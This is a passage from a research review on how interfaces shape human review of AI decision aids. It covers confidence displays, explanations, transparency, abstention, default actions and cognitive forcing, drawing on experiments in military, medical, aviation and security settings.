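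People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to how well tested it was, while those with above-average trust were substantially more likely to follow the well-tested version. The rate of switching to AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices and over-reliance among people who know a little, but switching rates alone don't show who relied on the AI appropriately.

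### When the wording is the display

A language model's answer conveys confidence even when the interface shows no confidence score. An emergency dispatcher will probably take "The caller is describing a stroke" as more certain than "This could be a stroke", even if the model is equally likely to be right in both cases. Fluency and detail can also make an answer seem more certain without any explicit claim of confidence.

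*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigned to its answer. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did, so the explanations failed to convey some useful information. Rewording the explanations to match the internal confidence reduced both the overestimation and the difference in telling right answers from wrong ones.

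Hedges can help, but their wording matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people answers to medical questions from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Like any display of low confidence, a hedge helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Hedging every answer, like always displaying 75 per cent confidence, doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

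In a longer answer, one expression of confidence may have to cover many claims. If an incident summary contains ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the whole summary has only a 60 per cent chance of being free of errors. A "high confidence" label at the top would therefore be misleading about the summary as a whole, even though it would be accurate for each claim. Marking the doubtful claims individually would show the reviewer which ones to check.

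### Letting the aid decline to answer

An aid can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. In the running example, suppose the aid gives advice only in the clearer half of cases and leaves the harder half to a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time. Final accuracy is 80 per cent, the same as with an accurate confidence display, and the reviewer has fewer recommendations to read. But if time pressure reduces the reviewer's accuracy in the harder half to 55 per cent, final accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent, which is worse than following the aid in every case. Withholding advice is therefore risky when the cases left to reviewers arrive faster than they can handle them.

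Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI. The AI responded "No advice available" to two of the middle four questions for some participants, and always gave advice to the rest. Everyone received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers measured how often people changed their answers to match it.

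Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, letting the AI sometimes abstain raised acceptance of its advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues propose that constant advice tires experts because they must keep comparing it with their own judgement. In their analysis, however, lower mental demand accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

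In this experiment, accepting more advice could do no harm because the advice was always sound. The AI abstained at random, not when its confidence was low. The results suggest that occasional abstention can keep confident users receptive to advice, but not that it helps anyone detect errors. A real aid that abstains will still give some wrong answers, and reviewers may check those less if they assume it would have abstained when its confidence was low.

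The screen also needs to show whether the aid declined to judge or found nothing. In *The Differential Effects*, participants saw an explicit message when the aid declined, and the question remained in front of them. In security monitoring, the absence of an alert looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer who takes it as an all-clear may miss a threat that the aid never assessed.

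## How much context and explanation to show

A low confidence figure gives the reviewer a reason to doubt an output but doesn't help them find out whether it is wrong. To help reviewers check, designers can show evidence about the case, such as the photograph behind a recommendation and its date. They can also explain how the aid reached its answer.

This extra information might expose an error, for example if the photograph shows a bus where the aid reported a missile launcher. It might help the reviewer understand the aid and predict when it will fail, though that may not settle the present case. Or it might only make the reviewer feel surer. Researchers can test whether it exposes errors or only reassures people by comparing responses to right and wrong outputs. Reviewers will reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones if the information exposes errors, but will accept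 more of both if it only reassures them.

### More reports about each target

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process, so that extra information stops improving their decisions or makes them worse. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2016) tested for it in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*. In the first of two experiments, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory sent four platoons around a grid map to capture targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and short text reports gave its location. Each report had a 50 per cent chance of being right; otherwise it was one square off. Participants could sometimes find the exact square by combining reports. For example, if one report gave C7 and another gave C9, the target had to be at C8.

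Participants took an average of 19 seconds to capture a target when they received one report about it, and 21 seconds when they received five or nine. The difference could easily be due to chance. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five or nine reports than with one, so the extra reports contained useful information that people failed to use.

Marusich and colleagues concluded that participants may have reached the limit of their ability to combine information. But a person who stopped to compare nine reports had less time for the next target, while the program could read reports without neglecting anything else. Sending a platoon after the first report and moving on may have been sensible.

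In the second experiment, one student in each of 28 pairs read the reports and marked likely locations, and the other moved the platoons. Pairs in which both students could see everything were no faster than pairs in which each saw only what their role required. They also rated their grasp of the situation lower, at 3.04 out of 4 compared with 3.32, and trusted their partners less.

All the information in these experiments was relevant to the task, so removing irrelevant material from a display is not enough to prevent overload. Software could help by combining the reports and marking C8 on the map, but the reviewer would then need a way to check that it had combined them correctly.

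### Showing what the aid is doing

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, sets out what a display should show about an aid's work. It borrows from the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it, and projects what will happen next. The model has three levels, and a display at each level also includes the information from the levels below. For an aid that recommends sending a boat instead of a drone to search an area, the levels might look like this:

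| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is trying to do | "Send the boat to area B. Priority: avoid discovery." |
| 2 | Why it recommends this | "The boat is harder to spot. Rain will slow the drone." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Arrival in 14 minutes. The effect of fog on speed is uncertain." |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) with people who managed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, but response times and workload did not.

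In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because it had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Transparency may have helped because a participant who knew what information the software had used could compare it with what the commander wanted and see what was missing. The display did not have to contain the contrary evidence, as long as the participant had it from another source. If the software and the reviewer rely on the same faulty report, even a perfect account of the software's reasoning will not reveal the error.

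Software that is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time also gives people a strong reason to read its explanations. Reviewers might read them much less carefully if the software were wrong once in 200 cases.

Showing uncertainty has had mixed effects. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding it to the interface did not increase trust any further. In tests of a similar interface, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. Neither result is a good reason to hide uncertainty, because showing it is meant to help people decide when to doubt the aid, and that may make the display less pleasant to use.

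### Accepting more right advice without catching more errors

Later experiments measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the study in which confidence labels did not improve overall accuracy, 131 students also worked with both low and high transparency. They had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the vehicles' scores.

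The low-transparency display showed only how much importance the aid gave to each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid considered better on each factor, with bar graphs of its calculations. If the aid had taken rain into account, a rain symbol appeared above the relevant bar. If it had overlooked the rain, the symbol appeared only on the map, so participants could find the aid's mistakes by comparing the map with the graph.

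With high transparency, participants accepted more of the right recommendations, made correct decisions faster and reported slightly lower workload. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations.

Sensitivity, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, can improve because reviewers accept more right outputs, even if they catch no more errors. Suppose an aid is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of its right outputs and rejects 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If transparency raises acceptance of right outputs to 88 per cent but leaves rejection of wrong ones unchanged, final accuracy rises from 75 to 81 per cent, and d′, a measure of sensitivity, rises from about 1.1 to 1.4. Ten of the 25 wrong outputs still get through. The improvement is useful where rejecting good advice is harmful, but it does not meet a legal or safety requirement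 for reviewers to stop errors.

One explanation is that students used the graphs as a shortcut. They had to compare each graph with the map to check the aid fully, while accepting its calculations saved them from doing their own. They also had to notice that a symbol was missing to spot an overlooked factor, which is probably harder than noticing one that is present.

Other studies differ on whether transparency helps people catch errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which higher transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from right advice. In another experiment it describes, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid was. Higher transparency helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but not from the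 more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may not have examined the display closely when they expected the aid to be right. If so, transparency is least likely to help people catch errors in the highly reliable aids that organisations most want to use.

Reviews of the wider research are more favourable. Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023) found that greater transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. Studies of experts in realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found better performance with greater transparency. But "more accurate use" can mean accepting more good advice or rejecting more bad advice, and the overall finding may not show which.

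### Less time to read

Reading an explanation takes time, so a deadline might remove its benefit. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to complete a vehicle-selection task with an automated aid. The shorter limit made participants use the aid less accurately and increased their workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Designers who add transparency to a rushed task can therefore expect some improvement, but reviewers will probably still perform worse than they would with more time.

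The format probably matters a great deal. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 48 words in 12 seconds, which leaves no time to compare them with anything. A graph showing two scores side by side is much faster to read than a paragraph describing them.

Another option is to let reviewers open the details when they want them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, compared this with displays fixed at low or high transparency. People chose the more detailed, high-transparency display for 41 per cent of missions, and were more likely to choose it when a mission seemed difficult. How risky the decision was did not affect their choice, although checking is likely to be more useful when an error would do more harm.

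Letting people choose did not make their use of the aid more accurate. The permanently detailed display did not improve accuracy in these two studies either, though it did speed up decisions. When the researchers combined all their results to date from this task, they found that higher transparency improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. The accuracy benefit therefore seems real, but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

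The result on risk is a reason to show important evidence by default in high-tempo operations. For example, if a target is close to a school, the map should show the school without the reviewer having to ask.

### Explanations that people can check

For the many AI systems that don't calculate a small set of scores that a graph can show, explanations may highlight the words or parts of an image that influenced the output, or give reasons in ordinary language.

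*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of AI recommendations on three tasks. Two involved judging the sentiment of reviews, and the third used questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with its help, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

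Choosing an AI no better than the participants was important. If an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to accept its answers will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them find errors. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both people working alone and people working with it.

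Fok and Weld (2023) suggest a reason for these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions than either they or the AI could make alone only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Many explanations instead describe what influenced the AI. If an AI highlights the word "exploded" in an emergency call and reports a bombing, the dispatcher learns why it gave that answer, but not whether the caller was describing a bomb or a burst water pipe. Showing the surrounding sentence would be more useful.

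The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this argument, because the highlighted path let people see where a wrong answer crossed a wall. Few operational decisions can be checked so easily. A reviewer can check that a vehicle in a photograph has a gun barrel, but no explanation of the photograph will prove who is inside the vehicle. Fok and Weld acknowledge that many tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

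Experts may get more from an explanation because they know what to look for. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that factory workers inspecting products and radiologists examining chest X-rays performed better when the AI added a heatmap of suspicious areas. A heatmap shows experts where to look, and they can then judge that area directly. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, also found that experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Better accuracy in such studies may still come partly from people accepting more good advice.

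Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies are a useful warning, but designers can't depend on them because a wrong explanation may be consistent.

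### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Explanations might also make people less reluctant to use an AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler reconstructed the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where expected collateral damage was high, and adding explanation features reduced the aversion.

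In the comparison behind this result, which Shereshevsky (2026) describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap between the two groups disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

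This study is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine. Its participants were military personnel, and the replica resembled a system in use, whereas most research on reliance studies students and online workers. But the findings are narrower than the terms "algorithm aversion" and "automation bias" may suggest.

The comparison was between two sources of intelligence, not between the AI's advice and a person's own judgement. Preferring the human source is a mistake only if the AI is at least as accurate. If the AI makes more errors, or errors that are harder to detect, approving fewer of its recommendations is reasonable. Officers may also reasonably be more cautious about collateral damage if they know less about how the AI estimates it.

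The result on automation bias has a similar limit. A key question in the project plan in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* was whether personnel would defer more to intelligence from AI than from human analysts. The study found that they did not. But a person could trust the AI less than an analyst and still fail to check the work of either. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, by contrast, researchers knew which messages were wrong and could count how often people followed them.

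Less aversion therefore doesn't show that decisions improved. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 strikes that analysts recommend and 50 of 100 that an AI recommends. If explanations raise approvals of the AI's strikes to 60, the gap disappears whether the ten extra strikes are all against valid targets or all against civilians. The gap would also disappear if the explanations instead lowered approvals of the analysts' strikes to 50.

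The abstract also reports that explanation features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations". More careful thought could well lead to better decisions, but showing that it did would require an experiment that includes known errors and measures how many of them participants catch. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason to run that experiment before treating higher approval as a success.

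People may also ignore what the system shows them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that observed participants making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, rather than relying on surveys alone. The findings suggest that people do not necessarily take an AI tool's data into account, and an explanation cannot affect a person's decision if they never consider it.

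### What to put on the screen

The most useful facts to show with each output are probably those that could change the reviewer's decision. These might include the source and date of the evidence, any evidence against the output, and any important information the aid did not have.

Naming the source lets reviewers give more weight to reliable evidence, but a wrong label can do more harm than no label. In Marusich and colleagues' second experiment, one source was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Pairs who saw each figure attached to the wrong source took about 28 per cent longer to capture targets than pairs who saw no figures, and about 52 per cent longer than pairs who saw correct ones. Pairs who saw correct figures were not significantly faster than those who saw none. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives more direct support for showing sources, because the sources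 reduced reliance on wrong answers.

A display should also make clear when several reports have the same origin. If a target is initially equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and two independent sources that are each right 80 per cent of the time call it hostile, the chance that it is hostile is about 94 per cent. If the second source copied the first, the chance is still 80 per cent. Showing the copied report on its own line would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

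The display should give the date of the observation, because a recent database update may be based on an old photograph. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to what appears to have been faulty historical data. The usefulness of an old observation depends on how quickly the situation changes. If half of all vehicles of a certain kind leave a site every six hours, a particular vehicle in a day-old photograph has only a 6 per cent chance of still being there. The same photograph could be good evidence of a bridge's location. A display could therefore set the age limit by type of target and warn the reviewer when evidence is older than that. None of the experiments above varied the date alone, so the case for showing it rests mainly on this reasoning and on failures in practice.

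Showing reviewers evidence against an output has more experimental support. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge factual claims with help from either a language model or a search engine. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. When the model gave arguments both for and against each claim, this over-reliance fell, but people did not do significantly better than those with a search engine. A model can produce a plausible argument for either side of most questions, so always showing both may also make reviewers doubt correct outputs.

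Contrary evidence from outside the model should be more useful, particularly if the display makes the conflict obvious. Some of the students Manzey and colleagues tested opened a reading that contradicted the aid's diagnosis and later remembered it as normal. If the screen showed "expected if the diagnosis is right: normal flow" beside "measured: low flow", the reviewer would not have to remember the expected value and make the comparison. The two lines would take only a second or two to read.

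Missing information is the hardest of the four to display. The Naval Ocean Systems Center reports, based on observations from naval exercises, that when tactical information is degraded, people often delay decisions and ignore other relevant sources, so they act on a mistaken picture of the situation. A message such as "no drone video since 14:10; ground radar available" could help with both problems by identifying the gap and pointing to another source.

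Software can report that an expected input did not arrive, but it cannot report a fact that nobody designed it to look for. Designers can partly address this by listing the inputs a decision normally requires and marking those the aid did not use. The students who had to notice a missing rain symbol might have caught more errors if the screen had shown "rain on route: not included". To produce that message, a separate program would have to compare the map with the aid's calculation. Once such a program exists, it may be better to correct the calculation than to ask a hurried reviewer to do it.

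## The order of steps, defaults and deliberate friction

Reviewers can have the right evidence on the screen and still approve a wrong output, because the workflow affects how they use that evidence. A designer decides how much of the decision the AI makes, whether reviewers see its answer before forming their own, what happens if they do nothing, and how much effort approval takes.

### Information, options or one recommendation

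A decision aid can support four stages of work: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might point out abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. It can also do more or less within each stage. When helping to choose an action, for example, it might list every option, rank the best few or offer only one. Researchers call these the stages and levels of automation.

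Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared several versions of an aid in a simulated targeting task with 18 participants. One version organised the relevant information, and three others helped with the choice itself, from listing options to recommending one. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When the more reliable aid was wrong, participants made less accurate decisions if it had helped with the choice than if it had only organised the information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds of help.

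A likely reason for the difference is that people given a recommendation can skip the comparison, while people given only organised information must make it themselves and may notice a fact that doesn't fit. Organising the information offers less protection if the information is often wrong.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found a similar trade-off across 18 experiments. It used rank correlations, which run from 1 (more automation always goes with better performance) to −1 (always with worse). The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, but −0.34 after the automation broke down and people had to take over. In the six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing or carrying out an action, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown.

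The −0.90 suggests a sharp boundary between informing people and choosing for them, but it appears to come from only two experiments, both of which used Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation. The meta-analysis is also less direct evidence about review than Rovira and colleagues' experiment, because a breakdown is easier to notice than a wrong output. Jamieson and Skraaning have broader reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, where they expect systems to behave in ways that simple tasks don't reveal.

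Designers can make this choice separately for each step of a job. To plan the US Navy's control display for Tactical Tomahawk missiles, Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps between noticing an event and acting on it. They considered it as important to identify the steps that should not be automated as those that could be. Leaving a decision to the reviewer takes longer, because they must work out an answer that the aid could have given immediately.

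### Who answers first

Reviewers who answer before they see the AI's output should be less likely to copy its mistakes, because they are less exposed to anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

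Radiologists who saw the AI's assessments from the start reported 71 per cent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered first. The flag, a red triangle beside any finding the AI scored at 60 per cent or more, seems to have made a difference. Among radiologists who saw the triangles from the start, the share of findings reported rose from 20 per cent for scores just below 60 to 48 per cent for scores just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Radiologists in this second group rarely revised their answers, so most of the smaller rise probably came from the images rather than the triangles.

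The extra agreement with the AI brought little benefit because radiologists also agreed more often with its mistakes. On the findings least open to dispute, radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately were right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 62 per cent when it was wrong. For those who gave their own answer first, the figures were 94 and 66 per cent. At those rates, showing the AI's answer immediately improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right far more often than that, but the differences between the two groups are small compared with their margins of error.

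Answering first did not seem to take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists' speeds varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a minute, which is all the time some fast-paced decisions allow. Those who answered first revised only about 5 per cent of their answers that differed from the AI's, and they rated the AI less useful.

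Laypeople in simulated court cases were much easier to sway. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave correct assessments in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66 per cent of people who answered before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who answered after seeing it.

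That advantage largely disappeared once the people who had answered first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent of them were right at that step, compared with 34 per cent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. The counts imply that 67 of the 150 chose "medium", a compromise between the answer the evidence supported and the AI's answer. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, answering first again led to better initial judgements, but not to better decisions once people had seen the AI's errors.

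The radiologists may have kept their answers because of their expertise, but the screens also differed. A radiologist's own answer stood unless they changed it, whereas participants in the court task had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made that assessment the starting point even for people who had already given their own. A designer who wants the first judgement to count should probably leave it on the screen and make it as easy to keep as the AI's.

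A recorded first judgement is also useful because it reveals disagreement. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, with AI giving a second opinion and a third party resolving any conflict. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 22 per cent of cases, and a third party who examines only those cases will see 85 per cent of the aid's errors. If the reviewer sees the aid's answer first and copies it, many of those disagreements never appear.

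With very little time, however, early help may be worth more than independence. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a water contamination dispute and asked them to write an essay recommending what the city should do. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents:

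| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start scored significantly higher than those who had it at the end. Many people with late access said they could not use it effectively. With 30 minutes, those with late access scored higher than those with early access, but no difference in scores between any two groups was statistically significant. The one clear benefit of late access over no access with 30 minutes was that people's essays were less one-sided.

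The essay task measured how well people built an argument, not whether they caught errors. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so people lost little by trusting it. The results support giving reviewers organised information early when time is short, but they don't show that an early recommendation is safe.

### Action on approval or action unless vetoed

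Under management by consent, the system acts only if a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most for outputs the reviewer doesn't reach in time, because the system acts on them unchecked under management by exception but takes no action under management by consent.

As in the rule for when to check, p is the chance that an output is wrong and L is the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let D be the loss from failing to act on a right one. For an output that nobody reviews, exception is the better default if

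(1 − p) × D > p × L

If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, management by exception is better whenever failing to act on a right output is more than one-nineteenth as bad as acting on a wrong one. This is much more likely to be true of intercepting an incoming missile, where inaction can kill within seconds, than of a planned strike on a building, which can usually wait. The same software might therefore need different defaults for different actions.

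Pilots' preferences roughly follow this logic. In *Automation management strategies* (Olson and Sarter, 2000), a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, mainly because it kept them in control. They shifted towards exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. Time pressure is a good reason to use exception if delay is harmful, but high workload is a more doubtful reason, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice an action that needs stopping.

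Requiring consent does not ensure that people understand what they are approving. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to detect these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss problems in how the automation carried out an instruction when it did more than they expected.

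Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of an unexpected action. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits programmed for the descent. Pilots check that the computer has made the change they asked for, but often don't look for deletions they had no reason to expect. A consent screen should therefore list everything the system will change, including side effects, and make each change easy to see. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of pilots who opened the page containing an error missed it because the page was so cluttered.

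Management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person vetoes the action, leaves even less room for review when the veto period is short. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, by Cummings (2006), notes that operators of the Patriot air-defence system had only ten seconds to veto a computer's solution, too little time for many checks. Cummings also argues that interfaces can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that makes people feel less responsible for harm. Management by exception might increase that distance because the reviewer can allow an action by doing nothing, though routinely clicking to approve might do so too.

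Designers can also make a partial action the default. If a dispatcher has not responded to an alert about a possible cardiac arrest, software could send the nearest ambulance while the dispatcher continues the call, and the dispatcher could recall it if the alarm was false. This works when the first step is easy to reverse and spare resources are available.

### Making people think before they accept

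Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes reviewers think before they accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. In one forcing version, participants had to click to see its suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. In two comparison versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

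When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if the suggestion appeared immediately and 48 per cent of the time with a forcing step. They found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of these cases with immediate suggestions and 27 per cent with the forcing step. People without AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing step prevented only part of the harm from wrong suggestions.

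Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 56 per cent with immediate suggestions and 57 per cent with forcing. The AI was right in three-quarters of cases, so these figures imply that forcing reduced accuracy in those cases from about 72 to 67 per cent, cancelling nearly all the gain from catching more errors. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

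The three forcing versions did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to show that they work equally well, but it gives designers no reason to choose a 30-second wait over a quicker step.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but did not find the task more difficult or like the system significantly less. The study also found that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation may reflect differences between people more than between designs, since anyone who trusts an AI more is more likely to follow its mistakes.

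Forcing may also help least the reviewers it is meant for, those who aren't already inclined to think hard. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent correct when the AI was wrong. Others improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

In later experiments, answering first did not improve final decisions in the court task, and in Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles it took longer without a clear gain in accuracy.

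### Confirmation boxes, bulk approval and required reasons

Many systems add friction without requiring any thought about the case. An "Are you sure?" box can catch a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, but it is a poor way to catch a wrong output because it presents no new evidence and the reviewer has just decided to approve. If the right response is "yes" 99 times out of 100, people will probably learn to click it automatically.

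Bulk approval removes friction by letting a reviewer accept many outputs at once. If each output has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a batch of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who looks closely at five of the 50 has only a one in ten chance of finding any particular error. Checking a sample helps an organisation estimate the aid's error rate over many batches, but it doesn't make the current batch safe. Bulk approval is easier to justify when a wrong action would do little harm and the software has already separated out unusual cases.

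Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with an AI can discourage them from disagreeing. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, also makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. Agudo and colleagues report that an official who changes its assessment needs a second person to validate the change. They also cite reporting that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend.

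The low rate of disagreement covers prisoners at every level of risk, and the system may be right about most of them, so the rate does not prove that officials approve assessments without thinking. But when overriding takes more work than approving, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve in doubtful cases. A fairer design would require equal effort for both choices, or a second opinion whenever the consequences are serious, whatever the first reviewer decided.

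When reviewers must give a reason, how the interface asks for it also matters. If a menu offers "agree with assessment", giving a reason can become another routine click. Asking which piece of evidence supports the decision at least directs the reviewer to the evidence, and a colleague can check the answer later. Reviewers may still learn which answer lets them finish fastest, so an organisation should check whether the answers vary with the case.

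### One screen for a 30-second decision

Suppose a hospital's security software reports that a computer appears to have ransomware, which locks files until someone pays, and recommends disconnecting the computer from the network. An analyst has 30 seconds before the attack could spread to shared files. But if the computer displays patients' heart readings at a nursing station, disconnecting it by mistake could leave nurses unaware of an emergency.

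The analyst needs to know which program is changing the files, whether the hospital has scheduled a backup or update that would explain the changes, and what the computer is used for. Suppose reading this takes 12 seconds, reading the recommendation takes 3 and acting on it takes 3. That leaves 12 seconds for any extra steps. Rough estimates of the time each would take show which ones fit:

| Extra step | Time | Suitable here? |
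|---|---|---|
| Wait before the recommendation appears | 30 seconds | No, it uses all the available time |
| Typed reason of 15 words | 22 seconds | Only after the decision |
| "Are you sure?" box | 1 second | It fits, but adds no evidence |
| Own answer first: "attack", "harmless" or "unclear" | 2 seconds | Yes, if the evidence appears first |
| Question about a decisive fact | 6 seconds | Yes, for important equipment |
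| Approval by a second analyst | 60 seconds | Only after a reversible first step |

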